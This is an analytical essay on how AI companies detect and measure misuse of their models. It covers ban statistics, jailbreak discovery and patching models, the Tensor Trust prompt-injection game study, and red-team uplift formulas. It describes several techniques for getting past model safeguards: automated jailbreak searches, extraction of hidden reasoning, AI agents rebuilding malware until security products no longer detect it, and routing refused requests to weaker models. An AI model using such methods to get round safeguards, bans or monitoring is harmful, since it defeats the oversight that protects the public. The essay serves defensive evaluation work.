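First, something has to draw the company's attention to the misuse. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to posts in Kenya made to look grassroots. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Investigators looked into the request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

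Investigators then need enough evidence to work out what the user was doing, and careless users provide more of it. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude. According to OpenAI, a worker in the Cambodian scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A company is less likely to catch someone who never makes such mistakes, and will have less to publish if it does.

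Finally, the company chooses which cases to describe. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found, and that these cases are not typical misuse. The published cases may therefore be more elaborate than most misuse, and the most skilful attackers may be missing.

A systematic search can give a different impression from a set of striking cases. Anthropic describes five worrying biology cases in detail. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

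An absence of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers without permission). This may be because the stronger safeguards on these models worked, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of the period the report covers, or because Anthropic missed some misuse.

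One case offers more direct evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic says that staff at Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up after its safeguards degraded the results. So Fable's safeguards put off at least one determined group, but its members switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

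### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, far more than its case studies cover. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail about what the user had done. They summarised each remaining user's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques, which gave 13,873 recorded actions across 482 techniques.

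Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of them (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network they had already broken into. More of them may have done this without Claude, which the study could not detect.

The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. If they had multiplied the points instead, someone who built working malware with no known victims would have scored zero. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

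The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The increase has at least three possible explanations.

Attackers may have changed their behavior. Guru and colleagues report that recorded use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, which would make sense as AI agents improved. But the most common techniques changed little, and the median number of techniques per user was 16 in both halves of the year. These changes are fairly small compared with the large rise in risk.

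The researchers accept that detection may have changed. Suppose there were 1,500 attackers in each half of the year, 500 of them medium risk or higher. If Anthropic caught 20% of all attackers in the first half, it would have banned 300, a third of them in the higher-risk group. If it then learned to catch 51% of the higher-risk attackers but still only 20% of the rest, it would have banned 455, and 56% would have been higher risk, even though the attackers had not changed. Better detection could also raise the score of someone who behaved as before, because the scores draw partly on Anthropic's classifiers and threat intelligence.

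The selection of cases may also have changed. Suppose that in the first half, investigators documented 100 higher-risk and 200 lower-risk accounts well enough for the study. If they were busier in the second half, they might have documented another 100 higher-risk accounts but only 78 lower-risk ones. The higher-risk share would again have risen from 33% to 56%.

Anthropic could test these explanations by running its current detectors and scoring on whatever records it still has from early 2025, or by looking only at users reported by outsiders. If the higher-risk share rose as much among users reported by outsiders, better detection by Anthropic would be a less likely explanation. Until it does these tests, it is reasonable to believe some of the rise is real, but not to treat 56% as the share of attackers who are dangerous. Guru and colleagues also say the number of people using AI for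 cyberattacks is growing, but a study of selected bans can't establish that.

### Faster attackers or more capable ones

In October 2025 OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new tactics or novel offensive capabilities. In a summary, it said attackers were using AI to "move faster". OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for pieces of code that could have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere.

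Anthropic's 2026 report describes larger gains in speed, scale and depth. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The Chinese-speaking espionage group, which included two undergraduates, ran agents continuously to search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

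The companies disagree less than these descriptions suggest. Anthropic also says that none of the attacks depended on an entirely novel technique. OpenAI asked whether its models had provided anything that attackers couldn't get from public sources, whereas Anthropic asked how much more an attacker could do with AI. An attacker who uses AI to do the work of a ten-person team may cause far more harm than they could without it, even if they use only familiar techniques. The cases also come from different periods. Most of Anthropic's are from 2026, when attackers had better models and ready-made software for running agents.

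Neither company could observe what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. The French-speaking hacker might have got into ten of those targets unaided, or none. Unlike an uplift trial, a disruption report has no comparison group working without AI, and the company, which is judging its own product, chooses which attackers to include after seeing what they did.

### An attacker that automated its response

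GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Spies have traditionally used a piece of malware until security companies learned to recognise it, and then had to write something new. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 had AI agents do this rewriting. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. They then placed the new version on temporary servers, ready for use. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

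Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detection methods faster than security companies can develop and deploy them. It doesn't say how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how much of an advantage the group gained. Microsoft's July 2026 report on the group's method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi supports part of the case.

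Attackers can also automate their search for ways around an AI company's safeguards. Anthropic found that a lab had sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The developer of the platform for life scientists instead used a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote an automated test to check that none of them reached Claude.

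Attackers can test malware privately on their own copy of a security product, but they have to send a jailbreak to the AI company to test it on a hosted model. This gives the company a better chance of catching an automated search for jailbreaks while it is still running.

### Why counts of bans are hard to interpret

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and one reseller's account that served more than a dozen customers. It also linked nine accounts to a group that wrote software for attack drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

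A rise in bans can mean that a company is catching a larger share of attackers or that there are more attackers. Suppose a company bans 300 attackers one year and 600 the next. If there were 1,000 attackers in both years, the company caught 30% of them and then 60%, and 400 escaped in the second year. If the number of attackers doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the company caught 30% each year, and 1,400 escaped in the second.

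A ban also does not show that the company prevented harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the system, which runs on local models. A refusal does not show that harm was prevented either. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

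A ban may also get credit for preventing something that would have failed anyway. Anthropic stopped a French company's network of about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a real audience, but most of the articles it identified had drawn little visible engagement, so the network might never have built one.

Attackers' own records can make an operation look more successful than it was. According to CNA, the Russian operators in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for even if they had not been involved. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports appeared to use misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' effectiveness. A company that relied on these records would overstate the harm and perhaps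 the benefit of its ban.

### Estimating how many attackers a company missed

Outside reports can help a company estimate what share of attackers its monitoring catches. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, also estimates the total number of malicious accounts. It requires two separately compiled lists of malicious accounts and the number of accounts that appear on both.

Suppose the company's monitoring finds 300 malicious accounts, and outsiders such as researchers and other companies find 80. Forty accounts appear on both lists. The company has therefore found half of the accounts that outsiders know about. If it has also found half of all malicious accounts, the total is

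300 × 80 / 40 = 600.

Together the two lists contain 340 different accounts (300 + 80 − 40), so both sources missed about 260 of the estimated 600. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 480 to 710, counting only the uncertainty due to chance.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the company is equally likely to find an account whether or not outsiders have found it. Both the company and outsiders will usually find careless attackers more easily. The table shows how 1,000 malicious accounts could produce the same lists.

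| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by the company | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Found by outsiders | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Found by both | 38 | 2 | 40 |

The calculation still gives 600, but the true total is 1,000, and the two sources missed 660 accounts instead of 260. The overlap is large because both lists consist mostly of careless attackers. If there were another 5,000 accounts that neither source could detect, the estimate would still be 600.

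Sharing tips also makes the estimate too low. Suppose 20 of the 40 shared accounts were on the company's list only because outsiders had reported them. The company then found 280 accounts itself, 20 of which were also on the outsiders' list, and the estimate becomes 280 × 80 / 20 = 1,120. Companies do share tips, as the Kenyan case shows, so they should record who found each account first.

Some errors make the estimate too high. An attacker may use different names with different companies, so investigators may miss that two accounts belong to the same person. If they missed 20 matches, the true overlap would be 60 and the estimate would fall to 400. The estimate is also too high if the sources look for different things, such as when outsiders mostly report scams and the company concentrates on malware. But with lists of careless attackers and many shared tips, 600 is more likely to be too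 low than too high.

### What companies would need to publish

Disruption reports would be much better evidence if companies gave the dates of the first misuse, the first alert and the ban for each case, so that readers could work out the time to detection. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives some dates for one campaign. It began on July 1, 2026, grew sharply by July 24 and 25, and involved a cluster of more than 15,000 users, whose activity OpenAI had fully disrupted by July 28. The campaign lasted about four weeks, but OpenAI stopped it within days of the surge. The article does not say when OpenAI first noticed the campaign, so readers can't tell how long detection took or how long OpenAI then took to respond.

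Companies should also publish return rates, such as the share of banned attackers they found using the service again within 30 and 90 days. They would need to explain how they recognise returning users, since a falling rate could mean either that fewer came back or that the company recognised fewer of them. Anthropic says that the operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days, but one case can't show how common this is.

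Missed cases are the hardest to measure. Checking random accounts is almost useless when attackers are rare. If one account in 100,000 is malicious, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. A company could instead hire people to imitate attackers without telling the monitoring team, and publish the share that the team caught. When it improves a detector, it could also run the new version on stored conversations and report how many attackers the old one missed.

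Finally, companies should estimate the harm done before the ban and say who confirmed it. For the French-speaking hacker, for example, Anthropic could say how many of the 14 break-ins happened before its first alert and how many between the alert and the ban. If most came before the alert, faster detection would have prevented more harm than a faster ban.

Some of this information could help attackers. For example, a hacker who learned that a company usually takes ten days to notice a stolen key could plan to finish before then. Companies could wait several months and publish only averages over many cases, while letting an independent auditor check the individual records.

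## What a test of one fixed version gets wrong

Researchers who run a frozen test choose the participants and how to measure success, and they can include the comparison group that disruption reports lack. But attackers and companies behave differently after release than testers and companies do during a frozen test. The table lists six errors that can result from using a frozen test to estimate risk after release.

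| Side | How the test differs from real use | Resulting estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Testers have too little time | Too low |
| Attacker | Testers don't share jailbreaks | Too low |
| Attacker | Testers don't learn from earlier failures | Too low |
| Defender | The company exempts testers from bans | Too high |
| Defender | The company doesn't patch what testers find | Too high |
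| Defender | The company later replaces the safeguards | Too high if the new ones are stronger, too low if they are weaker |

Few tests contain all six errors, and their sizes vary, so a test can overstate or understate uplift overall. Volunteers who work alone for two weeks might miss a jailbreak that an online forum would find in a day. Experts on exempt accounts might find one that an ordinary user would have lost dozens of accounts trying to find. Uplift can also fall without any change to the model when other tools start to offer the same help, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example.

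### Time, sharing and learning

How long it takes to break a model's safeguards depends heavily on which jailbreaks other people have already found. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. On the second, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. If the researchers had barred testers from looking up known jailbreaks, the first model would have seemed much safer than it was.

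Known jailbreaks also stop working as models improve. Hall's count fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, so an attacker with a list of old jailbreaks had fewer usable ones with each release.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack. The models blocked nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks came from software that adjusted each new attempt based on how the last one failed. Researchers who only replay a fixed list of prompts would miss most of these successes.

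### Bans, patches and new safeguards

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic and OpenAI systems, but only after hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. Such an exemption matters less when an attacker can easily replace banned accounts. If a search takes 100,000 requests and the company bans each account after 500, the attacker needs 200 accounts. If each takes 6 hours to set up, that adds 1,200 hours of work, which would put off most people. A group that can create an account every minute would need 3 hours and 20 minutes.

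Companies can also respond to suspicious accounts without banning them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high risk. Testers whose accounts are never flagged as high risk would face weaker safeguards than an attacker whose account had already been flagged.

Researchers often test a different version from the one the public gets. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI found a universal jailbreak, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that one of its own automated attacks succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after the company changed the safeguards. Someone who saw only the first figure would overestimate the risk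 from that attack after release, though the second figure doesn't show how well other attacks would work.

Later changes can also weaken safeguards. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in July 2026 and loosened its biology safeguards in August, so a test from June could overstate the later risk in cybersecurity and understate it in biology.

### How quickly experts find universal jailbreaks

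Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to give prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks with many steps. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI says it had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by the time of release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

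These times come from experts with unusual access. In the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI could see the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the system that checked answers, and how the classifiers labelled each request. An attacker has none of this and would probably need longer, and a novice longer still.

The times don't show whether safeguards are improving either, because they are for different kinds of misuse. The seven hours in the 2025 report were for biological misuse, while the six hours for GPT-5.5 were for cyber misuse, which companies have generally defended against less heavily. AISI found that difficulty can also vary within one model. An expert took five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of one recent system, but only 10 minutes for another kind of misuse.

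Different testers can also reach different results on the same model. Four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra before its September 2026 release and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company took steps to block them. Its staff had access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, which may have helped them find these jailbreaks. The criteria may also have differed, since the firms were looking for jailbreaks that left the model able to do the task well. Either way, the firms' result was not enough to conclude that nobody could get help with exploits.

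### A model of finding and patching

A simple model shows how far a frozen test can be from the risk that a responsive defender actually faces. Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 days on average to find, and the company then takes 3 days on average to patch it, counting from its first use. The safeguards alternate between periods when they work and periods when they are open, meaning that attackers have a working jailbreak. Over a long time, the share of days when they are open is

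3 / (30 + 3) = 9%.

If a second company takes 15 days to patch each jailbreak, the share is 15/45, or 33%. Only the first company would stay within the 10–20% that Anthropic expected as a maximum for highly effective public jailbreaks.

Suppose testers attack the same safeguards for 14 days. If their chance of finding a jailbreak is the same every day, the probability that they find nothing in t days is exp(−t/30), which is 63% for 14 days. To have a 95% chance of finding a jailbreak, they would need about 90 days.

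A careless reader would conclude that attackers never have access from the 63% of tests that find nothing, and that they always have access from the other 37%, in which the testers find a jailbreak that nobody patches. If the company patches in 3 days, attackers have access 9% of the time, so most tests understate the risk and the rest greatly overstate it. The average over many tests would be 37%, about four times too high. For the company that takes 15 days, that average happens to be close to the correct 33%.

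A longer test makes testers more likely to find a jailbreak, but it also gives them more time to use one that a real company would have patched. The table shows the average share of the test during which testers have a working jailbreak, assuming that the safeguards work on the first day and that patching times vary at random in the same way as search times.

| Length of test | Chance of finding no jailbreak | Open, with no patches | Open, with patches in 15 days | Open, with patches in 3 days |
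|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 63% | 20% | 15% | 7% |
| 56 days | 15% | 55% | 27% | 9% |
| 180 days | 0.2% | 83% | 31% | 9% |

The result for the frozen version is about three times the result with 3-day patches in the 14-day test, and about nine times in the 180-day test. Researchers who lengthen a test to make it fairer to attackers therefore also need to represent patching, or their estimate may be worse than the one from the shorter test.

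### Where the model's assumptions fail

Under the model, a jailbreak is equally hard to find every day. In practice, the first day may be the easiest, since some old jailbreaks may still work on a new AI model. After that, attackers may get faster as they learn what works, or slower as patches remove the easiest methods. The average of 30 days could then be right for the first month but badly wrong for the sixth.

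It also assumes that only one person is searching for a jailbreak. If ten people search independently and share the first one any of them finds, the average time to find one falls from 30 days to 3. With 3-day patches, a working jailbreak would then exist half the time. Bans have the opposite effect. If a lone attacker loses half their time to bans, the average search takes 60 days, and a working jailbreak exists 5% of the time.

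The 3 days is an average, and a few jailbreaks that the company doesn't notice can raise it a lot. Suppose the company patches nine out of ten jailbreaks after 3 days, but the tenth stays in private use for 90 days. The average exposure time is then 11.7 days, and the safeguards are open 28% of the time. An estimate based only on the jailbreaks the company had patched would be 9%.

The calculation also assumes that nobody looks for a second jailbreak while the first one works. If people instead keep finding new ones every 30 days on average, at least one working jailbreak is available 9.5% of the time when patches take 3 days, and 39% of the time when they take 15. Dropping the assumption therefore changes the result little for a company that patches quickly and somewhat more for one that patches slowly.

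Finally, in the model, safeguards are either open or closed to everyone, but many jailbreaks unlock only some answers. The share of time safeguards are open is also not the same as the share of attacks that succeed. A full risk model would have to include the number of attackers and how much access each needs.

### What players learned in Tensor Trust

Direct evidence of attackers and defenders learning from each other is hard to get, because companies keep most of their records private. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*What Victims Take Away*, 2026) studied this learning in Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023. Each player had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, and wrote instructions telling the model to grant access only to someone who gave the right code. Other players tried to get in by sending the model their own text. If the model replied "access granted" and nothing else, the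 attacker took some of the money.

Players could read every attack on their account, along with the model's reply and the result. They could use this record to repair their defence or to reuse the attack on someone else. The researchers analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, of which about 416,000 were attacks on other players. The rest were mostly players' tests of their own defences.

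To find out whether players copied the attacks they received, the researchers compared each one with up to five attacks the player had not received, which people had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten their defence, but only 0.03% of the matched attacks. Of the reuse within two weeks, 81% came in the first day.

Players copied selectively, reusing only 0.7% of the attacks that had failed against them and about 1% of near misses, where the model began with "access granted" but added other words. Reuse was concentrated among players who were already attacking others, so the records mostly gave active attackers better material and rarely turned newcomers into attackers.

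Attacks that a player had received before first using them made up 9% of the attacks in this part of the study but 23% of the successful break-ins. They worked 16% of the time, compared with 4% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. This suggests that a test in which everyone starts from nothing would leave out some of the best attacks. Players chose to copy texts that had already worked, so the difference doesn't mean that sharing made a text four times as effective.

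Defenders also learned. After 27% of breaches, the owner returned to the game within a week. Of those breaches, 78% led to a changed defence within that week, and 32% led to one within an hour. Similar attacks then succeeded less often against that player. To check whether attacks had become less effective in general, Chen and colleagues compared this drop with the change for other defenders over the same period. The success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against players who had changed their defence (95% interval about 13 to 36 points).

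That estimate comes from only 203 breaches, because the researchers needed similar attacks on both the player and other defenders, before and after the change. These attacks were used more heavily than most. Players also chose when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to come back, so some of the fall may have other causes.

The repairs were far from complete. In the 218 breaches where similar attacks targeted the same player before and after the change, the attacks' success rate fell from 54% to 24%. A model that assumes every patch fully repairs the safeguards would overestimate defences like these.

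### How far a game carries over

The players risked only virtual money, and the game rewarded them for attacking. Nobody faced a police referral, and the game locked a breached account for at most an hour. People who want help with a serious crime have more reason to be careful, and someone with a valuable jailbreak may keep it secret. The rate at which players copied attacks is therefore a poor guide to how fast jailbreaks spread among real attackers.

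The defenders were also very different from an AI company. Most account owners did not return within a week of a breach, whereas a company has staff to respond. They wrote instructions for language models from 2023 and had no separate classifier to retrain on thousands of examples. Each repair protected only one account, and the attacker could use the same text on the next, so a company's patch should reduce the value of a shared jailbreak much more.

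In the game, as with a hosted model, nobody can use an attack without giving the defender a copy of it. But the game told players which attacks had succeeded, while an AI company has to recognise attacks itself. Companies may therefore respond more slowly than the players who came back.

The study is good evidence that people on both sides change their behaviour within hours or days when they can see what worked, which is fast enough to matter in a two-week test. But the 10.0% and the 24.5 points apply only to the game, so they aren't suitable for a risk estimate for an AI company.

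### When a frozen test is still useful

A service that changes during a test is hard to measure. If a company patches a jailbreak on the third day of one test and the tenth day of another, the results may differ because some staff were on holiday. Tests of a fixed version can be repeated and compared, which makes them especially useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old weakness. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra for this purpose and found that the model had not become materially worse at resisting them.

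Comparisons can still mislead if the attacks favour one model. Suppose two equally robust models each fail against 50 of 1,000 possible attacks, and 20 of those attacks work on both. In a test of the 50 attacks that beat the older model, the older model fails every time and the newer one fails 40% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its test of fixed attacks, where it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to score lower because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. It also tested the models against attackers that could adapt to each answer. GPT-6 Astra again did better than its predecessors, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

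The other main argument for testing one fixed version is that the test can serve as a worst case. If testers never lose an account and nobody patches the jailbreaks they find, a real attacker should do no better. This holds if the testers have at least as much skill, time and knowledge of existing jailbreaks as the attackers of concern, later updates don't weaken the safeguards, and new tools don't let people get more out of the model.

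Researchers can remove part of the uncertainty by testing the model without safeguards, so that the result doesn't depend on whether testers had time to find a jailbreak. If people as capable and persistent as real attackers got little help from the unprotected model, the company would not need to know how fast it patches jailbreaks. The Boston laboratory trial came closer to this than most because its models ran without classifiers, but its participants were novices, so its result does not set an upper limit on the help a trained biologist could get in a year.

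Even a test without safeguards or opponents may not give an upper limit on what a model can do. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models with their usual safeguards switched off had broken into a simulated company network with no human defenders. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities, partly because the models had done original security research it had not seen before. The missing defenders made the task easier than a real attack, but the models might do more with better tools or more attempts.

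A worst-case result is most useful when it is mild enough to show that the risk is acceptable. When it is severe, the company needs to know how much its bans and patches reduce the risk, and a test of one fixed version can't measure that. Two companies with identical safeguards on the day of the test should get the same result, even if one patches jailbreaks in 3 days and the other takes 15.

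## Estimating risk when safeguards are attacked and repaired

A risk estimate has to include the time attackers lose to bans and patches if it is to distinguish a company that patches jailbreaks in 3 days from one that takes 15. Clymer and colleagues propose that a red team, people the company pays to attack its safeguards, measure how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The company would then use those times to calculate how much damage the model adds each year.

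### Measuring evasion time

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of a dangerous project, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so that they can't tune the classifiers to them. If any requests are too dangerous to show even to testers, the company can substitute safer ones, but it has to show that it trains its safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals.

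Each tester tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible, in any order and any wording. The company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Testers can piece an answer together from several conversations and resubmit it repeatedly, up to a limit such as once every five minutes.

Each tester's result is a curve showing how many of their requests had been fulfilled after each hour of evasion time. Suppose one tester gets nothing for 40 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets 20 requests fulfilled an hour. Another finds only narrow jailbreaks and needs two hours for every request. After 39 hours the second tester has had 19 requests fulfilled and the first has had none, but after 50 hours the first has had 200 and the second 25. Which tester is more worrying depends on how long attackers keep trying, so the company needs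 the whole curve, not just a success rate.

The testers should be better at getting past the safeguards than the attackers the company is worried about, whom Clymer and colleagues define as novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Testers can use the internet, other AI models and a budget for buying jailbreaks. Testers who don't try hard would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, so contractors get a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and the company drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also avoids testers who own its shares, since they would gain if the model passed.

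Finally, the company combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test, because an attacker may work longer than any tester did. This step involves a lot of guesswork, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues prefer to continue testing after release.

Existing tests provide some of the data for such a curve. In the human tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants reported how long each jailbreak took to develop, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. These tests can show how long a universal jailbreak took to find, but participants may misremember their hours, and those who give up may never report any.

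*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) accounts for unsuccessful attempts with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for waiting times. It counts the strategies and conversational turns an attacker uses before the first jailbreak. A tester who stops after 100 hours without success is treated as needing more than 100 hours, which doesn't mean that nobody could succeed.

### Adding the cost of bans and patches

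Clymer and colleagues test bans separately from jailbreaks. If the company kept banning its testers, they would spend much of their time getting new accounts rather than looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more by chance. In the main test, the company therefore tells testers when it would have banned them, lets them carry on, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks.

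Suppose a tester works for 10 hours and would have been banned twice. If the second team needs 30 hours on average to get a new account, the tester's evasion time is 70 hours, compared with 22 hours if the team needs 6. The second team can't legally buy a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate how much time that would save. The company has to repeat the ban test only when it changes its identity checks.

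A time penalty is a simplification, because a ban can also make an attacker give up or use up their last available identity. The attacker may then never get back in, so adding 30 hours understates the ban's effect.

Some real tests also examine parts of a system separately. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI turned off some safeguards and enforcement so that testers could probe individual components. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen the safeguards, and AISI then tested them again.

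Patches are harder to represent because a tester works much faster than an attacker. The hypothetical company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request on the list answered in an afternoon, before the next patch. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real attacker must spend most of each day on other work, such as laboratory experiments, and can use only a few answers.

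To make up for this, the company patches after 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled a set number of requests, whichever comes first. That number, three in the paper's example, is the most that an attacker could use in a day. The tester must then get past the patch to continue. RapidResponseBench measured patches against altered attacks the researchers chose, whereas these testers can try whatever they think will work.

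If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the company learns little about how well its patches work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making edited copies of each jailbreak and giving them to many testers, who each continue from there. If 20 testers receive copies, the company can judge its patching from 20 results instead of one. It should not count these as 20 discoveries, though, or it would greatly overstate how often attackers find jailbreaks. And because the copies all come from the same jailbreak, all 20 results will probably look good if the original happened to be easy to patch.

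### The uplift formulas

The company next has to convert evasion time into harm. For any situation, the expected damage per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over the different amounts of time attackers are willing to spend. Multiplying it by the number of attempts a year gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying that by the damage from each success gives the risk, R.

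The uplift from the safeguarded model is the risk with it minus the risk with no AI model:

U = R(post) − R(none).

The company can estimate the chance of success without AI, and with an unprotected model, from expert judgement and tests of the model's abilities. It then works out the chance with safeguards from the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker with the unprotected model would take r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same attacker needs an additional E(r) days to get those requests answered. Under the equation, the attacker then has the same chance of success as with the unprotected model, but reaches it E(r) days later.

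| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| t | Time an attacker spends on an attempt |
| f(t) | How attempts are distributed across different lengths of time |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI model |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected model |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded model |
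| r | Number of harmful requests fulfilled so far |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected model |
| E(r) | Total evasion time needed to fulfil r requests, including time lost to bans |

R(none) uses p_none, R(pre) uses p_pre and R(post) uses p_post. The paper's formula for R(none) contains p_pre, but this must be a mistake, since the paper defines R(none) as the risk when no AI model is available.

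### A worked example

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success does 100 units of damage, and every attempt lasts 100 days. The chance of success is 1% without AI. With the unprotected model, it is 0.05% for each day of useful work, so an attacker who works for all 100 days has a 5% chance.

Now suppose that the attacker spends one day evading safeguards for each useful day. Only 50 of the 100 days are then useful, and the chance of success falls to 2.5%. If the attacker makes three requests a day, those 50 days cover 150 requests. In the equation, r/Q and E(150) are both 50, so p_post(100) equals p_pre(50), or 2.5%. If bans take up another day for each useful day, only a third of the attacker's time is useful.

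| Situation | Useful days | Chance of success | Risk (units a year) | Uplift (units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1% | 10 | None |
| Unprotected model | 100 | 5% | 50 | 40 |
| One day of evasion per useful day | 50 | 2.5% | 25 | 15 |
| One more day lost to bans | 33.3 | 1.67% | 16.7 | 6.7 |

The misprinted formula would give an uplift of 25 − 50 = −25 in the third row, which would mean that releasing the model had prevented attacks.

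The first day of evasion cuts the uplift by 25 units, and the day lost to bans cuts it by only another 8.3. Bans would have looked more effective if the company had added them first, so the company can't assign each safeguard a fixed reduction in risk.

If attackers lose four days to evasion and bans for each useful day, the uplift is zero. If they lose more than that, the formula gives a negative uplift, which would be right only if they kept using a model that slows them down. They could stop using it, so the company should treat a negative result as zero.

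Two sets of safeguards can give the same result in this example but different results for other attackers. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 50 days to find and then works permanently. An attacker with 100 days still gets 50 useful days, but one with 200 days gets 150. If the attacker instead had to spend a day on evasion for every useful day, 200 days would give only 100 useful ones. Fast patching therefore matters most against patient attackers, because they have to keep spending time to regain access.

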